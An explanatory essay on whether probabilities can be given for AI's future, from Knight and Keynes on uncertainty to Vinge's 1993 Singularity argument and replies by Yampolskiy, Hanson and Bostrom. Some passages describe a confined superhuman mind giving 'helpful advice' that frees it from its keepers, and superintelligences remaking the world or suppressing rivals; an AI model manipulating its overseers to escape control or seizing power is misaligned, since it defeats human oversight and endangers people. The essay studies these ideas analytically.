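# Whether AI's future can be given probabilities, and Vinge's singularity argument

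## What it means for a future to have no probabilities

Researchers, professional forecasters and company staff often give probabilities that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe, or that machines will match human ability by a given year. Some critics think these numbers are too high or too low. Others argue that no such number can exist, because advanced AI would be so unlike anything in the past that nobody can say how likely any particular future is. Whether this second group is right depends on what a probability is and what a person needs to know before stating one. Economists were arguing over both questions before digital computers existed.

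In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works at the AI company Anthropic on making AI systems act as people intend, wrote on X that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%, as the L.A. Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). People in the field call such a figure "p(doom)", the probability of doom. The BBC then asked Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, about the figure. According to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, Hinton called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" and thought it very foolish to assume a risk as low as 1%, but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that the figure isn't based on data and makes a wild claim sound scientific.

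Hinton's answer sounds contradictory, because if nobody can give a sensible estimate, it is hard to see why 1% is foolish. Three simpler cases help show what he might have meant.

### A die and two urns

A roll of a fair die has six possible outcomes. These make up its outcome space, the full list of mutually exclusive possibilities over which probabilities are spread. Because the die is symmetric, each outcome has a probability of one in six. Economists reserve the word "risk" for situations like this, in which the outcome is uncertain but the probabilities are known.

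If an urn holds red and black balls in unknown proportion, the outcome space is still complete, since the next ball must be red or black, but the odds are unknown. A person about to draw can still have a credence, which is a degree of belief in a claim expressed as a number from 0 to 1 (many theorists tie it to the bets the person would accept). If the person has no reason to favour either colour, a credence of 0.5 in red seems natural. That number describes the person's ignorance, not the urn, and someone who had counted three red balls for every black one would have a credence of 0.75. Daniel Ellsberg later made this kind of urn famous in the theory of choice.

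The last urn is worse because nobody knows what kinds of thing are in it. It might hold balls, coins, a live wasp, or perhaps an object for which no word exists yet. Splitting belief evenly no longer works, because the share for "red ball" will be a half, a fifth or a hundredth depending on how many kinds of object the person thinks of. Adding "something else" completes the list but gives very little idea of what to expect. Philosophers call the failure to conceive of some of the possibilities unawareness.

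So two people can both say "I have no idea what will come out" when one knows the possible outcomes but not their proportions, and the other doesn't know what all the possible outcomes are.

### Knight's three kinds of probability

The standard reference for the distinction between risk and uncertainty is Knight (1921), *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*. Frank Knight, an American economist, wanted to explain why businesses earn profits. Losses with known odds could not explain them, because a business can treat such losses as a fixed cost. A fairly constant share of champagne bottles burst in the cellar, for example, and the producer counts the breakage as a cost, like wages. Knight concluded that profit had to come from uncertainty that nobody could turn into a fixed cost. To isolate it, he sorted probabilities by how closely the cases they were based on resembled one another.

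Knight called a probability *a priori* when the cases are identical except for pure chance. A mathematician can calculate the odds for a perfect die, and Knight thought it ridiculous to find them by throwing it a few hundred thousand times. Statistical probability comes from counting. Insurers can't work out from principles the chance that a building will burn down, so they tabulate past fires. Because the buildings differ, the resulting figure applies to the group as a whole. Knight doubted that anyone would confidently assign a "real" chance of fire to a particular building on a particular day.

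That leaves estimates, where there is no valid basis for grouping cases. Knight's example is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory. He weighs what he can, but too few other situations resemble his to support a useful table. In modern terms, he lacks a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the present one for their frequencies to guide a forecast. In the next chapter, Knight proposed "risk" for measurable uncertainty and kept "uncertainty" for the unmeasurable kind, which economists now call Knightian uncertainty.

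Knight's argument does not rule out every forecast of AI catastrophe. He wrote that people in the manufacturer's position do make judgments of probability, and he thought this fact could hardly be overemphasized. They form an estimate, then estimate how far to trust it. He also denied that there is a clean line between countable and unique cases. He held that nothing in experience is absolutely unique, so a person who accepts looser resemblances can always build some class, such as other factory extensions or all the past decisions of the same manager. The manufacturer's confidence takes the form of a fraction, but Knight thought it "fatally misleading" to treat that fraction as an objective, measured chance of being right. On this account, Hubinger may say "above 10%" as long as nobody uses the figure the way an insurer uses fire statistics.

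Knight held that measurable risks matter in business because firms can pool them, so that gains and losses across many cases cancel out. When a single case can't be pooled with others, he thought the difference between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty makes no difference to how people act. He doubted that an intelligent person would ever treat a case as wholly isolated, except when a whole fortune or a life was at stake. Human extinction is about as isolated as a case can be, so his remark fits it well. Knight is partly describing how people feel about their own estimates, which doesn't prove that they ought to act on them. But his remark doesn't support the idea that unmeasurable uncertainty rules out making estimates.

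### Keynes and the price of copper

In *The General Theory of Employment*, a defence of his theory against its reviewers, the British economist John Maynard Keynes (1937) gave examples of what he meant by "uncertain": the prospect of a European war, the price of copper and the rate of interest twenty years ahead, the obsolescence of a new invention, and the position of private owners of wealth in 1970. On these matters, he wrote, there is "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever". He did not count roulette as uncertain, and he considered life expectancy only slightly uncertain and the weather only moderately so.

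The new invention is the item on that list closest to AI. Yet Keynes did not advise against acting. He thought the need to decide compels people to behave as if they had multiplied each advantage and disadvantage by its probability and added up the results. They do this, he thought, by treating the present as a better guide to the future than experience warrants, assuming that current prices already reflect what is coming, and copying the majority. Judgments with so flimsy a foundation are liable to change suddenly and violently. A figure for AI catastrophe that stayed around 10% mainly because eminent people keep saying 10% would be a judgment of this sort.

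The passage is more an assertion than an argument, and much depends on the words "scientific" and "calculable". Anyone with a long enough record of copper prices can tabulate how far the price moved over past spans of twenty years and obtain a rough frequency. Keynes could answer that nothing guarantees the next twenty years will resemble the earlier ones. That is true, but it is also true of the weather, to a lesser degree. His own "slightly" and "moderately" suggest that uncertainty comes in degrees. If so, the useful question about AI is how uncertain its future is.

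### Four meanings of "no probabilities can be assigned"

The claim that AI's future can't be given probabilities can mean at least four things. Each requires different evidence, and a person can accept one and reject the rest.

Saying that a future has no probabilities may mean that there are no frequencies from which to calculate them. On the frequentist view, as Mises Daily describes it, probabilities exist only where people can repeat a trial and compare each event with others of the same class. People have not built superhuman machines repeatedly and recorded how often humanity survived. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor considered possible reference classes, including animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. They concluded that we can learn nothing from them about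 whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Evidence on this point would consist of comparable cases, or of a tested theory that can substitute for them. Astronomers use such a theory to estimate the risk from asteroids. Nobody has recorded an impact that threatened humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate to large ones from the relation between size and frequency. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that estimate but think the method works only because the system is purely physical. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes a more modest attempt of the same kind for AI, in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of AI-caused disasters of many sizes, starting from a loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. The smaller disasters can be observed and might help forecasters estimate the chance of larger ones. That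 would require small and large AI disasters to have common causes, which nobody has shown.

A different claim is that no single probability is rationally required. Two people may share all their evidence, hold credences of 2% and 15%, and both be reasonable. Some numbers can still be ruled out. On the most charitable reading of Hinton's answer, 1% lies outside the reasonable range, 10% lies inside it, and nobody knows how to narrow the range to a single number. Data alone can hardly settle whether the claim is true, since it concerns what evidence obliges a person to believe. Persistent disagreement among informed people is suggestive at most. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and practised forecasters tried to persuade one another about extinction risks, and few changed their minds. The evidence may permit both views, or one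 side may have been reasoning badly.

Sometimes people say a future has no probabilities because nobody can list the outcomes. Harford retells a story about strategic planners at a large mainframe maker who forecast world demand for computing power in millions of instructions per second. Their figures may have been perfectly accurate, but the planners had not thought seriously about what form the computing would take, and much of it went into laptops and game consoles. Knight also allowed for events so revolutionary that failing to foresee them hardly counts as an error of judgment.

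The relevant evidence here is how often, in past forecasts, the thing that mattered was missing from everyone's list. But the claim has less force against some questions than against others. "AI will have killed all humans by the end of 2036, or it will not" logically leaves nothing out. Possibilities can again be left out when somebody judges how likely the first half is, because that means thinking through the ways it could happen, and Hinton spoke of "countless" ways. Even a yes-or-no question needs fixed wording. Hubinger wrote of the next decade, while Shendruk restated his claim as extinction by 2030 and a summary in the L.A. Times had it as "this decade". These claims cover different periods, and a careful person would not hold the same credence in all of them.

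Finally, a critic may accept that people can produce numbers but argue that the numbers are too weak to guide action. This is Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument. They don't object to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise, only to basing public policy on the results. They point to the spread of estimates in the 2022 tournament. Among the AI experts, the median estimate for human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. Among the practised forecasters, the median was 0.38%, and three-quarters of them gave 1% or less. A high estimate from the experts was at least a hundred times a low estimate from the forecasters.

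A record of accuracy on questions similar enough to extinction, if any are, would count against this claim. How much the spread between estimates matters also depends on the decision. An inexpensive precaution may be worth taking at both 0.38% and 12%, whereas a ban on a whole line of research may be sensible at one end of the range and absurd at the other. Hinton seems to mean his own figure as a warning, which doesn't need the precision that setting a budget would. DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋*, a Chinese account of his interview with the *Guardian*, reports that he denied predicting anything. He said that nobody would get into a car that had a 10% chance of rolling over, and that he gave the number to convey that the danger is real and serious.

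### From "unpredictable" to "no probabilities"

Many people who doubt AI forecasts argue that because we cannot predict what will happen, we cannot say how likely anything is. Hinton came close to this argument on the BBC. He said that humans have never created beings that may soon be smarter than themselves, so "we don't know what's going to happen", and then said that there is no sensible estimate.

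As it stands, the step fails, because an outcome can be unknown and still have a probability. A person about to throw a die does not know how it will land, but the chance of a six is still one in six, and in 600 throws the number of sixes will almost always fall between 80 and 120. Knight made the same point about business, where nobody needs to foresee particular events so long as all the alternatives and their probabilities are known.

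The conclusion that we cannot say how likely *anything* is in AI's future therefore needs a further premise that is true of AI and false of dice. The four claims above are candidates, but some are too weak to support it. A single well-founded probability about AI's future, even a rough upper or lower limit, would refute the conclusion, and neither the absence of frequencies nor the absence of a uniquely rational number rules out such a limit.

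A stronger premise would challenge the model that the odds come from. The figure of one in six is based on a model of the die as a cube with six like faces, none of them favoured. If somebody swaps the die in mid-air for an object that nobody has examined, that model no longer applies, and there is no longer a basis for the figure. Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay on the coming technological singularity makes a claim of this kind, that superhuman intelligence would force people to discard their old models of the future.

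## Vinge's argument that superhuman intelligence puts the future beyond prediction

Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, used the word Singularity for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress and people's existing models of the future fail. He meant that people living before this point could not work out what would come after it. Mathematicians also use the word for a point where a function goes to infinity, but Vinge did not mean that anything in the world would become infinite.

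### Von Neumann, Good and the *Omni* column

In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam published a tribute to the mathematician and computer pioneer John von Neumann. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. Vinge (1993) quoted the passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* but thought that von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind. For Vinge, the essence of the Singularity was creating minds better than human ones. That could make the future much harder to predict, because people who fall behind a fast-moving technology can hope to catch up by studying it, but more study may not help if better minds are making the technology.

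The British statistician I. J. Good described the mechanism in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design still better ones. Good called this runaway process an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build one in the twentieth century. That forecast failed, but he evidently saw nothing wrong with giving odds on when an intelligence explosion would begin. Vinge complained that Good had not followed the argument far enough, writing that such a machine would no more be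 humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

The earliest known use of "singularity" in Vinge's sense is in his January 1983 column for the magazine *Omni*, according to the *Singularity* entry in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction. Vinge later called the column his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. The idea had come to him on a scientific panel the year before. He reasoned that once a human-equivalent intelligence existed, the "creative impetus" would soon stop coming from people, and what followed would be "in some sense unknowable". In the column he compared the transition to the centre of a black hole and wrote that it already troubled a number of science-fiction writers. To set a story more than a century ahead, he wrote, an author needed a nuclear war in between to hold back progress enough for the world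 to stay intelligible.

### The 1993 essay

Vinge gave the full argument in an essay for a March 1993 symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. He predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

Vinge described four ways superhuman intelligence could arise. Engineers might build a computer that was "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large network and its users might wake up as a single superhuman mind. People might become so closely linked to computers that they counted as superhuman, or biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect. Vinge called the linking of people and machines intelligence amplification and thought it was probably much easier than pure AI, because the hardest development problems are already solved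 in humans. He was also more confident that superhuman intelligence would arise because there were several routes to it. But the routes are less independent than this suggests, since by his own account all except the biological one depend largely on better hardware.

Vinge used an analogy with evolution to explain why progress would then speed up. Animals can adapt and make inventions, but often no faster than natural selection works. Natural selection tests a design by letting creatures live or die with it, so, in his words, the world "acts as its own simulator". Humans can run the test in their heads. For example, a person can imagine crossing a river on thin ice and reject the plan without trying it. Vinge thought this ability lets people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. He argued that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would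 open a gap as large as the one between humans and the lower animals.

The comparison gives a reason to expect acceleration, but it doesn't show how much. That also depends on how hard each further improvement is to find and how much testing still has to happen in the physical world. Vinge acknowledged that he had "only analogies to point to" for what the world would be like a month or two, or a day or two, after the event.

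Vinge also distinguished between weak and strong superhumanity. A weakly superhuman mind is a human-equivalent mind running faster. A strongly superhuman mind is different in kind, though Vinge admitted that it was hard to say precisely what it would be like. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of doggy living. A strongly superhuman mind would be to people roughly what people are to the fast dog. He thought that most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind, but that the best guesses about the world after the Singularity would come from thinking about the strong kind.

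Vinge again drew on his own trade for evidence that the future was already becoming harder to foresee. Writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to write specific stories about what technology may do, felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set their fantasies millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations led to the unknowable in the near future. By 1993 even interplanetary empires seemed to belong to a post-human age, as galactic empires once had.

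This testimony comes from a small profession, novelists, who have to fill a future with characters, motives and conversations that a reader can follow. A forecaster may need only to say whether some event will occur, so the wall could be opaque to novelists and still let forecasters predict a few broad outcomes.

Vinge's most important claim for forecasting is that the Singularity is "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

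### The argument premise by premise

Vinge wrote an essay, not a proof, and he never numbered his steps. They can be set out like this:

1. If progress in computing continues, people will soon create intelligence greater than their own, by one route or another.
2. That intelligence will then drive progress, including the creation of still greater intelligence.
3. Change will come much faster than in any earlier technical revolution.
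4. Strongly superhuman minds will act on ideas that no human could have thought of.
5. Some of the new minds will copy, merge and resize themselves, so that they are no longer separate, lasting selves of the kind people know.
6. People's present models of the future assume a familiar pace of change, human decision-makers and separate, lasting selves.
7. Therefore, once such intelligence drives progress, people must discard their present models.

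Premises 3, 4 and 5 give three different reasons for unpredictability, and each could be true while the other two were false.

Faster progress makes forecasting harder by bringing the distant future closer. Vinge expected that developments once thought possible only in "a million years", if ever, would probably happen in the next century. If so, forecasting the year 2100 is about as hard as forecasting a date hundreds of thousands of years away would be at the old pace. Speed also leaves people little time to notice that a model is failing and repair it. But speed alone does not make a process unpredictable. Engineers can predict the effect of an explosive charge that burns in milliseconds, and somebody who knew the new pace of progress could allow for it. Premise 3 therefore shows why the limit to prediction might be near, but not that there has to be one.

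The need to outguess a smarter mind is a deeper obstacle, because it would remain even if everything happened slowly. It arises only with strong superhumanity, which means more than thinking faster. A person who could predict a human colleague's decision might also predict the decision of a faster copy of that colleague, given enough time to think. Vinge made a similar distinction in a September 1998 message, *Singularity: Vinge responds*, about uploads, which are human minds copied into computers. He wrote that raising their clock speed would give only weak superhumanity, and that even immortality would have effects limited "to the compass of the original blueprint".

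Premise 5 is easier to overlook, though Vinge gave it the last part of his essay. He asked what happens when "pieces of ego can be copied and merged", and when a self-aware mind can grow or shrink to fit the problem. Ordinary ideas of good and evil, he argued, assume isolated minds that don't change and that communicate through narrow channels such as speech. He returned to the subject in the 1998 discussion, where some participants preferred to speak of a "horizon", which recedes as a traveller advances. In a message collected in Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Vinge replied that a horizon implies a traveller who stays the same person. He compared the coming change to the growth of a fertilized egg into a child, where calling the child an enhanced embryo leaves out nearly everything that happened.

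Changes of this kind could make a forecast neither right nor wrong. Suppose a demographer predicts that ten billion people will be alive in 2100. If minds can merge for an afternoon and separate again in different combinations, nobody can say what to count. The outcome space is then poorly defined, because present words no longer divide up the possibilities. Some questions would still have definite answers, such as whether any unmodified human being was alive in 2100.

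The argument depends heavily on premise 6, but the premise covers too few models. Many models assume human actors and a familiar pace of change, including most models in economics and nearly all in political forecasting. The conservation of energy assumes neither. If "our models" means every model that people have, premise 6 is false and the conclusion doesn't follow. If it means the models that novelists, economists and planners mostly use, the premise is plausible, but the conclusion doesn't apply to other models.

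### The "event horizon" thesis

The strongest reading of Vinge rests almost entirely on premise 4. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI and a founder of what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out this reading when he divided talk about the Singularity into three schools. He named one Event Horizon, after the boundary around a black hole from behind which no light reaches an outside observer. For each school, he separated a core claim from a strong claim.

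The Event Horizon school's core claim is that technology will soon improve on human intelligence, which has produced all social and technical progress so far, and that the resulting future will be far weirder than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that predicting what a superhuman intelligence would do requires being at least that smart, so the future after the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence is "absolutely unpredictable". Yudkowsky illustrated the strong claim with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's moves could play at its level.

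Yudkowsky named Vinge as the advocate of the Event Horizon school but placed himself and Good in another, Intelligence Explosion. He noted that the strong claims of the three schools tend to contradict one another. For example, anyone who describes 2099 by extending the steady growth of computing power past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI is trying to outguess a superhuman mind, which is impossible if the strong Event Horizon claim is true. Vinge avoided this mistake because he used the hardware trend only to estimate when the Singularity would arrive.

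It is harder to say whether Vinge held the strong claim. In a 2008 interview that Orban published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, Vinge put himself "more strongly on the side of the event horizon" than most people, and said that a goldfish could not understand their interview. But he immediately began to qualify this for the case where the transition takes years. The chess example, in any case, supports a weaker claim than "absolutely unpredictable", because a spectator who can't name Deep Blue's next move may still have a good idea of who will win.

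### Yampolskiy's proof

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, turned the chess point into a general argument. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, claimed to prove that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even when its final goals are known. He argued by contradiction:

1. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
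2. That person could then make the same decisions, simply by doing whatever the superintelligence would do.
3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

The proof depends on the word "consistently". A beginner can predict Deep Blue's move in a chess position with only one legal move, but that does not make the beginner a strong player. Step 3 follows only if the person can match the superintelligence across all its decisions, including the hard ones. The proof therefore rules out a person who gets everything right, but not one who gets many things right, or who is right about the result while being wrong about most of the steps.

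Step 3 also doesn't account for time. A person with a year to study a choice that a machine will make in one second might work out the answer in advance, even if the machine is far faster at everything. The argument therefore applies less strongly to minds that are only weakly superhuman, which fits Vinge's view that strong superhumanity is the kind to think about.

Yampolskiy linked his result to older limits in computer science, such as Rice's theorem, which establishes that no single procedure can decide for every possible program whether it will show a given non-trivial behaviour. The theorem applies however intelligent the programs are. It rules out only a method that works for all programs, so programmers can and do correctly predict what many particular programs will do.

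Yampolskiy included a caveat in the paper that leaves room for probabilities. "Unpredictability does not imply that better-than-random statistical analysis is impossible," he wrote, only that there is a limit to how well such analysis can do. The same proof and caveat appear in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). He also proposed measuring unpredictability with Bayesian surprise, which compares a predictor's beliefs before and after an observation. The predictor must have degrees of belief to begin with, so measuring unpredictability this way requires probabilities.

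Yampolskiy nevertheless read Vinge as describing a horizon "beyond which we can predict nothing". He supported this reading by quoting the passage about the opaque wall, in which Vinge was reporting what happened to science-fiction writers.

### What Vinge did and did not claim

Vinge said that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point" when explaining why he chose the word "singularity" in an interview with Kevin Kelly, the executive editor of *Wired*, published as *Singular Visionary* (Kelly, 1995). Elon University's database of early predictions about the Internet attributes the phrase to the same interview. "Completely unknowable" does not appear in the 1993 essay, though people often attach it to Vinge's argument, and critics in 1998 were already quoting it next to the opaque wall. In the same interview, Kelly offered Vinge an imaginary round trip to any date. Vinge chose fifty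 years ahead because the Singularity would have happened by then if he was right, and if he was wrong, fifty years would probably be long enough to show in detail why it couldn't.

His other descriptions were mostly milder. In 1998 he wrote that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. The economist Robin Hanson, who organized that year's discussion, concluded in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims* that Vinge did not mean "unknowable" literally. Vinge told the magazine *Reason* that events after the Singularity are as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm". A flatworm has no concept of opera, so the comparison is about possibilities that nobody can list. Vinge did not claim in the essay or in these later remarks that the future has no probabilities.

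Vinge made forecasts freely, and the essay contains one with dates. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent the past thirty years promising success within thirty years. To avoid setting a deadline that kept moving, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event occurred before 2005 or after 2030. The first date passed without it, and the second is still four years away. People are surprised by things they thought unlikely, so Vinge must have had a low credence in each of those two outcomes, though he didn't give a number.

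Vinge acknowledged that the inputs to his forecast were uncertain. He reported that at a workshop in August 1992, a minority of participants thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's power. Most agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that machines would match the brain's hardware in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believe, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion. If that minority was right, Vinge wrote, there might never be a Singularity, and hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work. His forecast was therefore conditional, and could be tested by whether hardware progress levelled off.

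The 1998 message contains a ranking as well. Hanson had asked 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, as he explained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, and an open debate followed on the Extropians mailing list, where enthusiasts discussed radical technology. Vinge wrote that if he were betting, which he called "really foolish", he would order the possibilities like this, from most to least probable:

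1. a very fast takeoff from systems made of many small networked processors;
2. no Singularity, because people never get beyond present software engineering and fail to manage complexity;
3. intelligence amplification, tied with "Metaman", a probably gentle merging of people and machines into one global organism.

He stamped the list with the date and the time to the second, and left the fifth place as a row of dots. The second entry conflicts slightly with the essay, since someone who considers "no Singularity" the second most probable outcome should not be very surprised if 2030 passes without one. Perhaps he thought the first entry was far more probable than the rest, or perhaps he had become less sure in the five years since the essay.

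Vinge also made predictions about the world after the Singularity. Without them, a defender of the strong reading could reply that the dates and the ranking concern only how the Singularity arrives, and that Vinge could consistently estimate those while refusing to estimate anything beyond it. In the same message, he wrote that the form of the post-human environment was not specified or restricted, that he liked to speculate about it, and that he regarded some of the resulting scenarios "as more likely than others". He added, with a smiley, that he shouldn't have any business speculating. In the essay, he made predictions with less hedging, for example that the world after the Singularity will involve networks of extremely high bandwidth. He also predicted how a confined superhuman mind would behave. If its keepers thought a million times more slowly than it did, it would, over some years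 of its own time, come up with "helpful advice" that would also set it free.

### The premise that has to be added

The step from "people must discard their present models" to "no probabilities can be assigned" requires another premise, roughly that a probability for an event is justified only if it comes from a model that works under the conditions in which the event would happen. If that premise is true and all present models fail after the Singularity, then no probability about the world after it is justified. Vinge never wrote anything like this premise, and his habit of calling some post-human scenarios likelier than others suggests that he didn't believe it.

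In July 1998, Dan Clemmensen wrote on the Extropians list that it was impossible to assign a probability to any physically possible action of a superintelligence. Hanson objected that this seemed clearly false if taken literally. Clemmensen (1998) agreed in *Re: The Singularity*, explaining that he could pick any number from 0 to 1 but could think of no reasonable way to defend one choice over another.

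Clemmensen's two reasons were that the possible scenarios cannot all be listed and that there is no rational way to choose a method for weighing the ones that are. In his examples, a superintelligence that wanted to become more intelligent quickly might turn the solar system into a computer, one that decided superintelligences were bad might destroy itself and humanity, and one that found humanity wonderful as it is might hide and suppress all research that could lead to a rival. He asked how anyone could give odds for the motives, or for the actions that would follow from them, and whether human ideas of motive and action would apply at all. In a reply under the same title, Hanson denied that there was any point at which people's knowledge of the future suddenly drops to nothing.

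This is a better argument than inferring "no probabilities" directly from "unpredictable", because it identifies what the probabilities would have to be based on and gives a reason why that basis is missing. But Clemmensen did not apply it consistently. In the post that started the exchange, he supposed that a superintelligence would begin as a partnership between a computer and at least one person, and he called it "the most likely scenario" that it would then grow explosively by adding computers without adding people. This was a judgment about what a superintelligence would probably do, and a few sentences later he declared such judgments impossible.

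Even if Clemmensen was right, his conclusion would cover only the world after a superintelligence exists. A forecast for a particular year also has to allow for the possibility that there is none by then. Let *S* be the arrival of the Singularity by 2050 and *E* some event by the same date, such as human extinction. The rules of probability give

P(*E*) = P(*S*) × P(*E* if *S*) + P(not *S*) × P(*E* if not *S*).

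Suppose a person gives *S* a probability of 2% and thinks *E* has a probability of 1% without it. If nobody can say anything about P(*E* if *S*), it could be anywhere from 0 to 1, but the total probability of *E* must still lie between about 1% and 3%, which is a usable answer. If the person instead gives *S* a probability of 80%, the total could be anywhere from 0.2% to 80.2%, which is nearly useless.

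The gap between the two limits always equals the probability of the Singularity. Someone who thinks the Singularity is unlikely by 2050 can therefore accept everything Clemmensen wrote and still make fairly tight forecasts for that year. Someone who shares Vinge's confidence about its timing can do so only if something can be known about what superhuman minds would do. To reject even the loose limits, one would have to argue that no probability for the Singularity's arrival is justified either, but Vinge was willing to give dates for it.

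## The reply that superhuman minds can be predicted in part

In a 1998 discussion organized by Hanson, several people who took Vinge's idea seriously argued that we can know something about what superhuman minds would do. Hanson had arranged the discussion because conversations about the Singularity usually ranged too widely to examine any one claim for long. The thirteen commenters objected most often to Vinge's claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. In his reply, Vinge remarked that other people usually doubted whether anyone could build a machine equal to a human mind.

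### Goldfish and insects

Vinge liked to compare people facing superhuman minds to goldfish facing people. Hanson, who was one of the thirteen, thought the comparison assumes that no creature can understand another far more intelligent than itself. He thought instead that goldfish fail to understand people because they seem unable to think abstractly at all. Humans can, and they have a general language for describing nearly anything, including minds unlike their own. Hanson noted that even some very stupid computer programs could already take in almost any explanation that was detailed enough. If this general ability is what counts, humans already have it and could study a mind as far above them as they are above goldfish.

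Hanson said much the same about complexity. One person can hold only so much in mind, but groups manage systems that no member fully understands. Damien Sullivan, another of the thirteen, made a similar point in the open debate among Finney and colleagues. He had heard that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747, and he thought large companies were already a kind of superintelligence. The chief executive is only human, but makes decisions that draw on more prior work than one person could do. Every day, people forecast what companies will do, with mixed results.

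Hanson (1998), in *Incomprehensible Minds*, suggested that researchers could use such understanding to imagine a "zoo of possible minds", drawing on the concepts they already had from AI, neuroscience and the philosophy of mind. They could then ask when people would be able to build each kind and which kinds competition would favour. He argued that anyone who calls superintelligence incomprehensible must believe that creatures nobody can now imagine will appear before much of this zoo has been built, and that those creatures will be the important ones. Hanson found this hard to believe. He granted that nobody could trace every interaction among so many minds, so predictions would become less definite, as they usually do.

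Hanson's argument is weakest on timing. He was confident that people could understand just about anything important "given enough of us and enough time", but a forecaster has to finish before the event. Another participant in the July exchange with Clemmensen imagined an 8086, an early, slow computer chip, trying to break codes that a far newer chip generates and changes every day. The old chip might eventually break a code, but by then the code would be out of use. It is also easier to follow an explanation than to have the idea first. A good physicist of 1850 could have learned quantum mechanics from a modern textbook, but no physicist of that time forecast the transistor. Hanson therefore gave good reasons to doubt that superhuman minds would always be beyond our understanding, but not to expect that we could understand much about them in advance.

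Hal Finney, a programmer, was willing to suppose that people might be to superhuman minds as insects are to people, and he asked what insects can predict. They probably understand nothing in the human sense, but their instincts amount to a model of the world, which can be right or wrong about humans. Butterflies avoid large animals, and this instinct serves them well because some people who approach a butterfly want to catch it. Fleas, lice and cockroaches have thrived alongside humans without predicting most of what humans do. Finney concluded that people might also get some simple things right about superhuman minds while missing nearly all of their mental life.

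His example refutes the claim that a much simpler mind can predict nothing about a more complex one. But insects acquired their instincts over many generations in which individuals with worse instincts tended to die. Those instincts work for things large animals have done repeatedly, and often fail when people do something new, such as spraying an insecticide. Humans have no such history with superhuman minds, and a species can't learn from a mistake that kills all its members. Any simple model of those minds that works will have to come from reasoning.

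### Bostrom's tracks

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who later became known for his work on superintelligence, complained that the word "singularity" bundled together three separate claims. He called them Superintelligence, Verticality and Unpredictability. Roughly, they say that minds smarter than humans will exist, that progress will become extremely fast, and that nobody can know beforehand what the world will then be like. Bostrom thought the first two could be true and the third false. He also stressed how strong the third claim is, since it says that knowledge of the world after the Singularity cannot be had, and not merely that people lack it today. (He added that anyone who believed this would have no reason to try to steer events.)

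Bostrom was fairly confident of some predictions. A superintelligence, he thought, would start colonizing space in all directions, in a sphere growing at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent agents were competing, economic reasoning would predict some of their behaviour. He then suggested that people might be able to predict much more, in an argument with four steps:

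1. People will create the first superintelligence, or become it, so they can influence what it values.
2. It will not change its most fundamental values, because greater intelligence does not by itself lead a mind to want something else.
3. Its technology will let it make the world conform to those values.
4. The world will therefore settle into one of a fairly small number of end states, each containing as much as possible of something that influential people valued when the first superintelligence was created.

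He called this the track hypothesis. Events might take any of several tracks, but once on one they would continue to its end.

If the hypothesis is right, it helps with the hardest problem in Clemmensen's argument, that nobody can list the possibilities. A forecaster would only need to list the values that a superintelligence's makers might plausibly give it and judge how likely each one is, rather than imagine every invention it might make.

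Such a forecast could still be very abstract. Bostrom admitted that someone who knew the universe would end up containing as much pleasure as possible might have no idea what physical structures would fill it, and would not know what the pleasure felt like. He wrote that superhuman minds could in this sense be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish, but that people could still usefully predict many aspects of those minds' behaviour.

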